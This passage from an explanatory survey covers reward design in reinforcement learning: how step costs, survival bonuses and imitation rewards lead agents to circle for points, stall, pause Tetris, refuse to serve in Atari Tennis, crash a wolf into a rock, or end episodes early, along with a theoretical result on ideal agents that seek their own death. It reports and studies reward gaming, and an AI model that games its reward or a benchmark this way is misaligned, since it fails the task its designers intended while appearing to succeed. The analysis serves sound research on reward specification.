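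| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | Lower (p = 0.03) |
| 0.99 | 7 | 50 | Lower, no test reported |
| 1 | 7 | Infinite | Lower (p = 0.0006) |

At a discount factor of 0.99, a trainer would have to make reaching the goal worth about 50 to compete with such a circuit. Few people would guess that they needed to. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit, which is 83.3%. (Other figures are in circulation. The 2014 article's own preview of its results gives 86.6%, and Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, give 66.7%, which looks like a mix-up with the share of trainers whose rewards were mostly positive.)

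Some trainers adapted their rewards to the agent's discount factor. Everyone who trained an agent with a discount factor of 0 gave mostly positive reward, while most of those at 0.99 and 1 gave mostly negative reward. One trainer, at 0.9, said that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. But half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward still created a positive circuit.

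This is some of the best evidence that penalizing delay reduces circling, because the trainers were assigned at random and only the discount factor differed. But the groups were small, and in an earlier paper on the same experiments, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone warned that other key values, instructions or algorithms might give different results. A discount factor of 0 is also an extreme way to penalize delay. An agent that ignores the future can't be led to circle by later praise, but it also can't plan a route, so the trainer has to guide every step.

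No group had a step cost. Knox and Stone considered making every reward negative, which, like a large enough step cost, would remove all positive circuits. They rejected the idea because it works only if every way of ending the episode counts as success. It would also prevent the trainer from marking some endings as failures.

### Making the goal a way to earn more

Knox and Stone's own solution was to make the grid task continue after the agent reaches the goal. The agent goes back to the start, and the rewards it earns from then on count towards the value of reaching the goal.

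In the earlier three-behaviour example, the loop earned 1 point every 4 steps, or 0.25 per step, and finishing earned 10 points in 20 steps, or 0.5 per step. Without a step cost, looping was better because it lasted longer. If the agent can finish repeatedly, finishing is better even without a step cost. Circling is then worthwhile only if it earns more per step than repeated trips to the goal. With the CoastRunners scores of 120 for circling and 100 for finishing, a circling run would have to last less than 1.2 times as long as a race.

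In the continuing version, which had 107 trainers, success no longer fell as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99. The group at 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, though its lead over the other groups below 1 was not significant. Only the agents with a discount factor of 1 did noticeably worse, and their difference from the 0.99 group was marginal (p = 0.057). Knox and Stone consider a discount factor of 1 generally unsuitable for tasks that never end.

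Agents that looked further ahead were also better at finding a new route after training. When the researchers blocked the shortest route for agents that had fully learned the task, 9 of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the goal within 100 steps. Only 1 of 14 did at 0.9, and none did at lower values. When the agents started from ten different squares off the usual route, 18 of the 19 at 0.99 reached the goal from all ten.

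These agents could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step, which isn't feasible in large tasks. Knox and Stone therefore tried a version that mostly updated squares near the agent's current position, as many practical algorithms do. The median number of steps before the agent first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250, even though the task was still a continuing one. They suspect positive rewards are again the cause. Squares that the agent keeps updating gain value, while distant ones keep their initial value of zero, so the agent prefers to stay where it has already been. If so, continuing tasks remove the incentive to avoid the goal, but an agent can still circle for a long time before it learns that.

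### Paying only once

Another way to deal with a circuit is to change the reward the agent earns from it. An early example is the simulated bicycle in a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Knox and Stone cite for its discussion of positive circuits. In the usual account, the reward function rewarded the agent for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so the agent rode in circles.

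A step cost could remove that circuit, but only within a certain range. Suppose the goal is far away and the reward is proportional to the distance gained. A circle of diameter d gains d on the half that heads towards the goal, over a path of length πd, so it pays 1/π, or 32%, as much per step as riding straight. A step cost above 32% of the straight-line reward makes circling unprofitable, and one below 100% leaves riding straight profitable. But if a fall ends the episode, an agent that can't yet ride straight would then gain by falling over. Charging the same amount for distance lost as the agent earns for distance gained avoids this, because any closed loop then earns exactly zero. (Rewards of this loop-neutral kind come up again later.)

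Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, compared a reward that can build up with one that can't. Their agent controlled a simulated factory worker and had to find ways for a mobile robot to hit that worker, so that engineers could fix the robot's safety system. A collision earned 100 to 200 points and ended the run. While the robot was moving without touching the worker, the agent earned 0 to 1 points per step, with more points the closer the robot was to the worker. A run also ended when the robot reached its destination or after 30 simulated seconds.

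When the rewards were added up over the run, the agent often collected rewards for near misses repeatedly. The worker walked in front of the robot until the robot's laser scanner triggered an emergency stop, moved away so that the robot started again, and repeated this until time ran out. Even the least valuable collision was worth as much as 200 steps at 0.5 points each, so the agent may have kept to near misses partly because collisions were hard to find.

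Huck and colleagues first tried to stop this by ending the run if the worker stayed in the scanner's zone for a long time without a collision. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. They then changed the reward so that the agent got nothing until the end of the run, when it received the highest risk score it had reached. Ten near misses now earned no more than the best one, and any collision earned far more. They found no reward hacking in these runs. Average computing time fell by 19% to 61% across all nine combinations of starting position and scanner setting. With the new reward, the agent also found more collisions than random testing in 24 of 27 comparisons, compared with 19 for the old one.

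Both rewards were tested in the same set-ups, with three random seeds each, so they can be compared directly, although Huck and colleagues stress that the comparison involves only one robot system. It didn't test a time penalty, and the maximum reward doesn't contain one, so a near miss counts the same at the start of a run as at the end. A step cost would have been riskier here, because one large enough to outweigh the reward for near misses would also have rewarded the worker for standing aside and letting the robot reach its destination, which ends the run without finding a fault.

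### Penalising repetition in Pokémon Red

A designer who can't remove the reward an agent collects by circling can penalise the repetition itself. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) did this for an agent learning the opening of the video game Pokémon Red. In early tests, the agent had paced between two tiles to collect small rewards for moving. The published reward still gives the agent 0.2 times the distance it moves, even when the tile isn't new, so if a tile counts as a distance of 1, pacing earns at least 0.2 per step.

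Mudireddy and Patibandla added three penalties:

- One applies when the agent has visited a position more than three times in an episode, and increases after five visits.
- Another applies when the last 20 actions contain a repeating pattern, such as alternating between two buttons.
- A third applies when the agent keeps returning to within a small distance of a recent position.

In samples of 1,000 episodes, the share that counted as loop episodes fell from 41.2% without these penalties to 4.7% with them. Mudireddy and Patibandla introduced all three penalties together and don't report testing each one alone, so it is unknown which was responsible. The size of the penalties suggests that the combination mattered. They chose values between 0.02 and 0.2 after finding that much larger ones made training collapse. A single penalty of 0.2 would at most cancel the reward for moving one tile, while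 two or three at once would make the agent lose reward overall by pacing.

The measure of success also overlaps with what the penalties target. An episode counted as a loop if the agent visited one position more than 10 times or triggered the repeated-action detector more than 20 times. An agent trained to avoid repeated visits and repeated patterns will do well on that measure whether or not it plays the game any better. With all its features, the system left the starting house in about 65% of episodes and reached the tall grass in about 60%, but there are no matching figures without the anti-loop penalties.

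Other features could have reduced looping too. Mudireddy and Patibandla gave the agent a map of the tiles it had already visited, and tested the map separately. Over 300,000 steps of training, the share of the town's tiles that the agent explored rose from 12% to 41%, and the average number of steps per distinct position fell from 4.8 to 3.1. The map changes what the agent can see but not its reward, so some of the pacing may have come from the agent not knowing where it had been.

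The three anti-loop penalties apply to repetition rather than to every step, so none of them is a step cost. An agent can walk for a thousand steps without a penalty if it doesn't repeat itself, but it loses a little reward if it has to cross the same doorway four times. For this game, that is probably better than a flat penalty on every step. Under the published reward, a step cost above 0.2 would make pacing a net loss if pacing earned only the distance reward. But the same cost would apply to every step of useful exploration, and long stretches of the game offer few other rewards.

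## Agents that stall or stand still when time is free

The Pokémon Red agent paced between two tiles because moving earned it a little reward. Other agents wait because playing would lose them points, or because they get reward for every step they last. Doing almost nothing works for these agents, so they don't need to find a scoring loop.

### When playing on means losing

As in the maze with a pit worth −1, an agent that loses more often than it wins gets a higher return by waiting than by playing. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and everything else 0, an agent that wins with probability p has an average undiscounted return of 2p − 1 if it plays and 0 if it waits. An agent that waits also gets no practice, so it may never learn to win more often than it loses.

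The table shows how a step cost affects an agent that wins 10% of its games. A game takes 100 steps, the time limit is 1,000 steps, and the agent can also lose on purpose at step 20.

| Behaviour | Return at step cost c | c = 0 | c = 0.0005 | c = 0.0015 | c = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play on | −0.8 − 100c | −0.80 | −0.85 | −0.95 | −1.10 |
| Wait for the time limit | −1,000c | 0 | −0.50 | −1.50 | −3.00 |
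| Lose on purpose | −1 − 20c | −1.00 | −1.01 | −1.03 | −1.06 |

Playing on is the best choice when the step cost is between about 0.0009 and 0.0025. Such a small step cost is enough to stop the agent from waiting here because waiting takes 900 steps longer than playing. But the range narrows as the agent wins less often, and below a win rate of about 4%, no step cost makes playing the best choice.

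Discounting makes waiting harder to discourage. With γ = 0.99, the lower threshold rises to about 0.008, roughly nine times as high, because most of the extra charges for waiting come too late to count for much. (The loss itself also shrinks with delay, but by less.)

### The program that paused Tetris

A famous case of stalling comes from a program that didn't use reinforcement learning. In *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, Tom Murphy (2013; not the Murphy cited earlier on discounting) described a general method for playing Nintendo Entertainment System games. The paper appeared at SIGBOVIK, a humorous conference, but Murphy insists in it that the work is real.

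The program starts from a short recording of a person playing. It searches the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for values that tend to go up during the recording, on the assumption that winning means some number is rising, such as the score, the level or Mario's position. It combines these bytes into ordered lists, such as a world number followed by a level number, in which a later byte counts only if the earlier ones are tied. It gives more weight to lists that rise more between the start and end of the recording.

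To choose its moves, the program tries about 40 short sequences of button presses in an emulator, simulates a set of possible futures after each one, and keeps the sequence that scores best.

Murphy's program did well on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and very badly on Tetris. It stacked the pieces worse than random play would and didn't complete a single line. Murphy suspects that it was rushing to place pieces because each one earns a few points. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused the game and never unpaused it.

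The objective had no term for losing. It measured only whether certain bytes were going up, and in Tetris these seem to have included counters that rose smoothly through the whole recording. The program also paused another game, Bubble Bobble, and Murphy thought this probably counted as modest progress because values such as the position in the music were still advancing. If that also holds for Tetris, pausing increased the objective as well as avoiding a loss. He didn't test this explanation.

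In Bubble Bobble, pausing was useful. With one life left, the program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds of game time, until its random search found a good sequence. It then unpaused and killed three monsters. In Tetris, with the pieces stacked to the top, there was probably no good sequence left to find.

An ordinary step cost would not have fixed this, because the program compares sequences of the same length. Only a penalty specific to paused frames could have changed its choice. The program could pause because the recording included presses of the Start button, which gets the player through the menus. Murphy considered banning the button but didn't like the idea of a special rule.

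### Atari agents that won't serve

Reinforcement learning agents have learned to stall in Atari games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) discusses Tennis and Pitfall, where an agent that presses buttons at random loses far more points than it gains. The agent therefore learns to do nothing, which in Tennis can mean never serving.

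Researchers usually score Atari agents on a scale where random play is 0% and a human baseline is 100%. In Tennis, random play averages −23.92 and the human baseline is −8.3, so an agent that keeps the score at zero by not serving gets 153%. Someone who saw only that percentage would think the agent had mastered the game. In Pitfall, random play averages −265 and the human baseline is 6,463.7, so a score of zero gets only 4%.

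The Atari benchmark originally had a cap on episode length, partly to make sure that every game ended. Toromanoff and colleagues say that agents still learn to do nothing with the cap in place. This is expected, because an agent that reaches the cap without serving scores zero, which is better than losing.

They recommend dropping the cap, apart from a practical limit of 100 hours, and ending an episode after five minutes without any reward. The five-minute rule also deals with emulator bugs. In BattleZone, the game sometimes froze so completely that 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the episode. But the rule doesn't penalise the agent for getting stuck, so although it saves computing time, it gives a Tennis agent no reason to serve. If the agent loses as badly as a random player, the penalty for stalling would have to be more than about 24 points to make playing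 the better choice.

The rule also doesn't stop agents that circle for points. In Bank Heist, an agent learned to collect the same reappearing bonus until the game timed out. Such an agent gets rewards often enough to keep the episode going.

Some agents stand idle because they haven't learned how to start the game, rather than to avoid a loss. In many Atari games, including Breakout, the player has to press a particular button to start, and sometimes again after losing a life. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents can get stuck for a long time because they don't press it. Breakout gives no negative points, so an agent there has no incentive to stand still. A researcher looking only at the score couldn't tell such an agent from one that refuses to serve to avoid losing points.

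These observations come from testing agents on many games. Toromanoff and colleagues did not test whether a Tennis agent trained with a step cost would serve.

### Rewards for staying upright

An agent may also stand still because the reward includes a survival bonus, even when moving would not reduce its reward. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) reports this behavior in simulated robots. In four of the six standard movement tasks it used, the default reward includes a bonus for every step until the robot falls over. The bonus is 5 per step in the humanoid task, so a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps receives 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright.

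Their method makes random changes to a simple controller and moves towards the changes that score well. When the reward included the bonus, the method found controllers that stood still for a thousand steps.

Standing still scored far below the best humanoid controllers in the paper, which averaged more than 11,500, or about 11.5 per step. But a humanoid that walked this fast would have to stay upright for about 435 steps to earn more than one that never moved, and an agent early in training usually falls long before that. Mania and colleagues describe standing still as a likely local optimum, meaning that small changes to the controller lower the score even though a very different controller would do much better. They say the bonus discourages the early falls an agent has to go through to learn to walk.

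To fix this, they subtracted the bonus during training, which amounts to adding a step cost of 5, and kept the default reward for the final evaluation. A humanoid then earns more by moving forward than by standing, even if it falls soon afterwards. The change could have taught a humanoid that can't walk to fall over at once, because standing still now earns slightly less than zero. The method avoided this, probably in part because forward movement is rewarded from the first step.

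In runs with 100 random seeds, the method succeeded about 70% of the time on every task except a two-legged walker, where it succeeded 20% of the time. All these runs left out the bonus, so they don't show how much removing it helped.

A survival bonus can also make benchmark results misleading. Earlier papers had treated a humanoid score of 2,500 or 5,280 as the mark of success. A humanoid that never takes a step passes the first threshold easily and gets about 95% of the way to the second. Mania and colleagues used 6,000 instead. They guess that the bonus was originally meant for agents that choose their actions partly at random, which keep moving whether or not the reward encourages it. (Imitation learners with all-positive rewards, whose episodes ran to the time limit, had in effect received a survival bonus too.)

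A much smaller bonus can still affect how an agent plays. Mohan (2025), in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, trained an agent on simulated tennis matches. The agent earned at least 1 for winning a point, lost up to 1 for losing one, and received 0.05 for every shot that kept the rally going. Mohan added the 0.05 to give the agent some feedback during long rallies. The trained agent won 98–100% of its matches but hit a defensive lob on about 60% of its rally shots, compared with an estimated 5–15% for professionals.

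Before adjustments for fatigue and the opponent's skill, a defensive lob in the simulator keeps the rally going 89% of the time, and an aggressive shot 69%. An agent that always lobs therefore collects about 0.40 per rally from the survival bonus, while one that always attacks collects 0.11. Mohan also gave the agent extra reward for attacking, but this comes to about 0.30 per rally, and the difference in survival bonus cancels nearly all of it. Some of the agent's caution was good play, since always lobbing wins 55% of rallies and always attacking wins 52%.

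Mohan also stopped matches at 750 steps and added a small penalty for leaving one unfinished, to discourage very long rallies. Unlike a step cost, this penalty applies only if the agent doesn't finish in time. In the win-or-lose example above, a penalty of more than 0.8 for reaching the time limit would make playing better than waiting, without making losing on purpose more attractive. Mohan made several changes to the reward, the learning algorithm and the training schedule during the project, so it isn't clear how much the penalty contributed.

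### Forty-turn fights in Slay the Spire 2

A time penalty was part of the fix in *Reward Shaping* (2026), one developer's account of training an agent to fight in the card game Slay the Spire 2. The player plays some cards and then ends the turn, after which the enemies attack. The developer trained with each of three rewards for an hour or two.

| Version | Reward | Fights won | Length of fights |
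|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | About 5% | Not given |
| 2 | A penalty for health lost, a small reward for killing an enemy | 40–50% | More than 40 turns |
| 3 | A penalty for health lost, −0.01 per turn, 1 to 2 for a win depending on health left, −1 for a loss | 70–85% | 4–8 turns |

With the first reward, the agent lost nearly every fight, and the reward did not show which of its 20 to 30 actions had mattered. The second gave it feedback at every step but also taught it to avoid ending its turn, because that was when it took damage. The agent would play its whole hand, including useless cards, before letting the enemies attack. Its fights dragged on past the five or six turns a reasonable player needs, until harmful effects that built up over time wore it down.

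The developer attributes this behaviour to the second reward penalising damage per step rather than per fight. That explanation is incomplete, because a reinforcement learning agent is trained on the total reward over the fight, and slow damage adds up. Discounting may be part of the reason, since it favours delaying the damage. As described in the account, the second reward also had no separate penalty for losing the fight.

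The developer noticed that something was wrong when episode length rose, slowly at first and then sharply. The problem wasn't visible in the win rate, which was still climbing and looked plausible. The developer now recommends tracking episode length alongside the win rate and the reward.

How much of the improvement came from the turn penalty is unclear, because the third version also added a reward for winning and a penalty for losing, and the developer didn't test the changes separately. The turn penalty was small by comparison. The penalty for a 40-turn fight is 0.34 more than for a 6-turn one, which equals the reward the agent would lose by taking damage worth 11% of its health in a fight it won. An agent that could save more health than that by stalling would still have a reason to stall. Winning instead of losing was worth at least 2, so the win reward and loss penalty may well have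 done more to shorten the fights.

The penalty also applied only when a turn ended. Long fights led to a larger total penalty, but the agent could still play useless cards within a turn without adding to it.

### Charging only when the clock stops

By default, MiniHack subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each step that doesn't advance the game's clock. An agent that walks into a wall for 100 steps loses 1 point, as much as it would gain by reaching the staircase.

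The penalty doesn't apply to stalling that uses up game time. In NetHack, the underlying game, searching the surrounding squares takes a turn even if there is nothing to find. An agent can search the same spot until the time limit, or walk back and forth between two squares, without penalty.

With MiniHack's other defaults, this does little harm. Dying earns zero, the same as running out of time, so an agent risks no reward by heading for the staircase. But if a designer changes the reward for dying to −1, an agent that reaches the staircase 30% of the time and dies the other 70% averages −0.4. It would do better to stay where it is and keep searching until time runs out, which earns zero.

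A penalty of this kind might have stopped Murphy's program from pausing Tetris, because a paused game makes no progress. It would not have made the humanoid walk, because simulated time passes while the humanoid stands still, and it would not have shortened the 40-turn fights. To discourage standing still and long fights, a designer needs to penalize steps on which the clock advances, which a separate MiniHack setting allows.

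## Agents that end the episode early when time is costly

A penalty on every step discourages an agent from standing still, but it also makes ending the episode more attractive, even through failure. When an agent is likely to accumulate large penalties and earn little reward, it may therefore get the highest return by failing quickly.

### The wolf that ran into a rock

The best-known example is a wolf-and-sheep game that went viral in China. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, the wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to end its life by running into a rock.

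The wolf loses 1 point if it crashes immediately and 0.1 points for each second of a chase that catches nothing, so a failed chase is worse than an immediate crash if it lasts more than 10 seconds. (If the wolf needs two seconds to reach the rock, it loses 1.2 points by crashing, and the break-even point is 12 seconds.) But a wolf that is certain to catch a sheep does better to chase it, even if this takes almost 110 seconds. Whether hunting or crashing earns more under this reward therefore depends on the wolf's skill.

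The skill the wolf needs depends on how long a failed chase lasts. The table assumes that the game ends at a time limit and that successful chases take half that long on average.

| Time limit | Return for catching nothing | Success rate at which hunting beats an immediate crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | −1 | Anything above 0% |
| 20 seconds | −2 | 9% |
| 30 seconds | −3 | 17% |
| 60 seconds | −6 | 38% |
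| 120 seconds | −12 | 69% |

With a 60-second limit, a wolf that succeeds 10% of the time gets an average reward of −4.7 by hunting. To make hunting its best choice, the designers would have to cut the time penalty below about 0.035 per second or raise the rock penalty above 4.7.

The designers did neither, as far as ChinAI reports. One of them, who goes by Sdust, said in a video that the main problem was too little training. With more iterations, the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep. This fits the arithmetic, because the reward already ranked a catch far above a crash, but a weak wolf's expected reward from a chase was low.

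More training helps only if the wolf still chases sheep now and then, since a wolf that always heads for the rock gets no practice at hunting. Most learning algorithms keep some randomness in the agent's actions, which may have given this wolf enough practice. The story is a single second-hand account, so it illustrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence that longer training usually solves the problem.

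### When an ideal agent seeks its own death

Even an agent with nothing left to learn will quit if all its rewards are negative. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove this for a family of ideal agents that includes AIXI.

In their framework, the agent takes an action and gets back a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. As in AIXI's model of the world, the probabilities of all possible percepts can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is

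L = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all percepts, given the history and the action)

Martin and colleagues interpret L as the probability that no percept arrives. Without a percept the agent can't choose another action, so they call this event death. They show that death has the same value to the agent as entering a state where the reward is always 0. The value is zero because rewards that never arrive add nothing to the total, so nobody has to set that value.

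Two theorems then describe an agent that knows exactly how its environment works:

- If all rewards are zero or positive, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death.
- If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

Both proofs compare the value of dying, which is zero, with the value of staying alive. Martin and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that at least one available action has a nonzero value. In the first case, that action's value must be positive, so it is better than dying. In the second, every way of staying alive has a negative value, so dying is better.

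The result changes if the designer gives death an explicit value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent that stays alive averages 0.6 per step.

| Rewards | Staying alive | Dying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0 | Stay alive |
| All lowered by 1, death left at its implicit 0 | −0.4 | 0 | Die |
| All lowered by 1, including an explicit reward for death | −0.4 | −1 | Stay alive |

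In the second row, the designer has lowered every reward except the implicit reward for death. If the designer makes death a state with its own reward, they can lower that reward too, which restores the original ranking.

The first theorem applies only when death is certain, so it doesn't rule out an agent accepting a high risk of death for a large reward. Neither theorem covers a mixture of positive and negative rewards, such as the wolf's. But the second proof requires only that every alternative have negative value, whatever the signs of the individual rewards. An unskilled wolf is nearly in that position, except that the rock carries a penalty of 1, so the wolf's alternatives have to be worth less than −1 for the rock to be the better choice.

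An ideal agent that has to learn about its environment, such as AIXI, can never observe its own death. Each risky step it survives makes it more confident that its surroundings are safe, so its estimate of the risk on the path it follows tends to zero even if the danger is real. It may still believe that an action it never tries, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. Ordinary training avoids this problem by running many episodes, so the wolf could die thousands of times and keep what it had learned.

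Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent trained this way would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of making itself still more capable. They admit that such an agent would itself be a hazard, and that giving it a fairly safe means of self-destruction is a hard design problem. It might also quit before doing any useful work, since the wolf learned to hit the rock before it learned to catch sheep.

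### Imitation learners that survive or quit

The sign of the reward also matters when a system learns its reward from examples. GAIL, the imitation method described earlier, trains a second network, called the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's moves from the expert's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a move came from the expert. The agent then receives a reward that rises with D, usually by one of three formulas:

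| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D, always negative | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas encourage moves that look like the expert's. But if the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every move, the first formula gives a survival bonus of 0.69 per move and the second gives a step cost of 0.69. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traces the resulting problems to the zero reward that these methods implicitly assign after an episode ends.

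In one example of how the always-positive formula encourages loops, the expert goes from A to B and then to the goal. An agent can go back from B to A once before finishing. The step back earns almost nothing, because the expert never takes it, but the agent then collects the reward for going from A to B a second time. With γ = 0.99, this detour increases the agent's return as long as the reward for going from A to B is at least about 2% of the reward for the last step, and in the example it is about 63%. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* derives a more general threshold. If a perfect discriminator gives a fixed positive reward for expert moves and zero for all others, an agent with no time limit does better to loop than to finish at any γ above 0.618.

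On some tasks the survival bonus helps so much that the agent hardly needs the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They fixed D at 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information from the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning, which trains an agent directly on the expert's recorded actions. A good score on such a task is therefore poor evidence that an imitation method has learned what the expert was doing.

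The same always-positive reward is harmful on tasks where success ends the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The agent had 600 human demonstrations to learn from and failed completely.

Even the formula that can take either sign gives mostly negative rewards early in training, because the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy moves and D is therefore low. Kostrikov and colleagues say that agents commonly respond by ending the episode early instead of learning to imitate. Like the wolf, these agents can't yet do what would earn them a high reward, which in their case is imitating the expert.

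Discriminator-Actor-Critic learns a reward r for the state after the episode ends, instead of implicitly setting it to zero. This adds γr/(1 − γ) to the return from ending the episode. If r matches the typical reward per step, stopping early neither raises nor lowers the agent's return. With this change, the agent quickly learned the arm tasks from human demonstrations.

#### Several ways out

A single reward for ending an episode is the same whether the agent succeeds or fails. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* tests this in three grid-world tasks that can end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift,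 the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava. The table gives the percentage of successful runs in these tasks and, for comparison, in Empty and DoorKey, which end only at the goal.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
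| Either sign | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |

The constant reward of −0.69 comes from an untrained discriminator, so this row shows what an agent learns from a step cost alone. The agent solved Empty every time. It never succeeded in RedBlueDoors, as one would expect if it went straight for the blue door. In GoToDoor it opened the nearest door. The paper's text gives a success rate of 25% there, the chance that the nearest of four doors is red, but the results table gives 38%.

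Once the discriminator was trained, agents given the always-negative reward succeeded in 83–93% of runs on the three harder tasks. A negative reward therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent quit early if it also indicates which exit the expert uses. Agents given a reward that could be positive or negative did better on all three tasks, but each figure comes from 60 runs by only three trained agents, so a gap like 93% versus 97% could be chance.

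Discriminator-Actor-Critic did worst of the trained methods whose rewards weren't always positive, scoring 26% in GoToDoor. According to the paper, this is because the algorithm gives the same terminal reward for opening the wrong door as for opening the right one. The experiment used its own version of the algorithm, with a different learning method, so the original might have done better.

#### When the safe formula fails

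A larger comparison, *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021), found almost the opposite ranking. It tested eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, with five random seeds for each. A score of 1 is roughly the expert's level. The second column describes how the standard versions of these tasks work and is not from Wang.

| Task | Can a fall or bad posture end it? | Always positive | Always negative | Either sign |
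|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The always-negative reward failed on all four tasks that can end early and worked on the two that always run to their time limit. This would be expected if the agents were quitting, because agents cannot shorten episodes of the other two tasks. The either-sign reward also did poorly on the four tasks that can end early, which fits Kostrikov and colleagues' account of early training. The learning algorithm also matters. When Wang used a different one on BipedalWalker, the either-sign reward worked very well, but the always-negative reward still failed.

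Wang concludes that survival bias, the tendency to keep an episode going, may be less widespread than people imagine, and that the bias towards quitting is much more common. The choice of tasks explains at least part of this finding. In the standard versions, only BipedalWalker has episodes that can end in success, when the walker reaches the far end of the course. On the other five tasks, an agent never has to give up a survival bonus to succeed. Wang also sees a conflict with Kostrikov and colleagues, but Kostrikov's group found that an always-positive reward failed on the arm tasks, and they agree that it suits tasks like Hopper.

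A survival bonus can be too large even when the goal is to survive. One of Wang's formulas, e raised to the power D, gives a reward of between 1 and 2.7 per step. It scored 0.56 on Hopper, 0.24 on Walker2d and about zero on Ant. Wang suspects that it harms early training because even moves that look nothing like the expert's receive at least 1.

### Driving rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

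Published reward functions for self-driving cars often give a higher return for driving and then crashing than for staying parked, though usually not because of a step cost. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined ten reward functions in detail in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. For nine, they could estimate the undiscounted returns of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. The car that crashed had the higher return in seven of the nine, including one for a racing video game, where safety matters less. They calculated these returns from the formulas rather than by training agents.

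The two reward functions that ranked the parked car above the crashing car both include a step cost. Most of the others went wrong by rewarding speed or distance while penalizing a crash only slightly. The reward in the original paper on CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes halfway gets 501 and the parked car gets 0. A car that creeps 400 metres safely before time runs out gets about 400, so crashing also outranks slow progress. Finishing the route gets 1,003, so a car that can drive well still scores higher by finishing than by crashing.

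In one case, a per-step penalty makes crashing score higher than staying parked. The reward, for a system that plans its own manoeuvres, penalises the car at every step for driving below its desired speed. Knox and colleagues estimate a total of −3,711 for the parked car and +175 for the crash. Without the speed penalty of about −6,000, the parked car would get about +2,290, well above the crash. The estimate assumes that the desired speed stays at 60 km/h, but the agent can lower it, which would shrink the penalty.

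The calculation that gave 10 seconds for the wolf also works for the three driving rewards with a fixed step cost. It gives the waiting time beyond which a stuck car would lose less reward by crashing immediately.

| Task | Crash penalty | Cost per second | Crash is cheaper after | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and sheep | 1 | 0.1 | 10 seconds | Not given |
| Roundabout | 10 | 1 | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
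| Intersection | 10 | 0.05 | 200 seconds | 20 or 60 seconds |
| Driving through crowds | At least 500 | 1 | At least 500 seconds | 120 seconds |

The last two rewards avoid this problem because time runs out long before a crash becomes worthwhile. They also correctly rank slow progress above a crash, since a car that takes 19 seconds to cross the intersection still earns 0.05, while a crash earns about −10.

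The roundabout reward has the same flaw as the wolf's, with an even smaller penalty for ending the episode early. Leaving the lane ends the episode with a 1-point penalty, so a stuck car would lose less by leaving than by waiting more than a second. But a moving car earns up to 5 points every tenth of a second, against a step cost of 0.1, so the flaw matters only for a car that can hardly drive.

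A step cost can also make a car accept more risk without making a crash attractive in itself. For the intersection reward, Knox and colleagues calculate that a car that crashes once every 0.11 km does equally well by driving or staying parked. Repeating their calculation without the step cost gives 0.21 km. The step cost therefore roughly doubles the crash rate at which driving is still worthwhile, because a parked car keeps incurring it.

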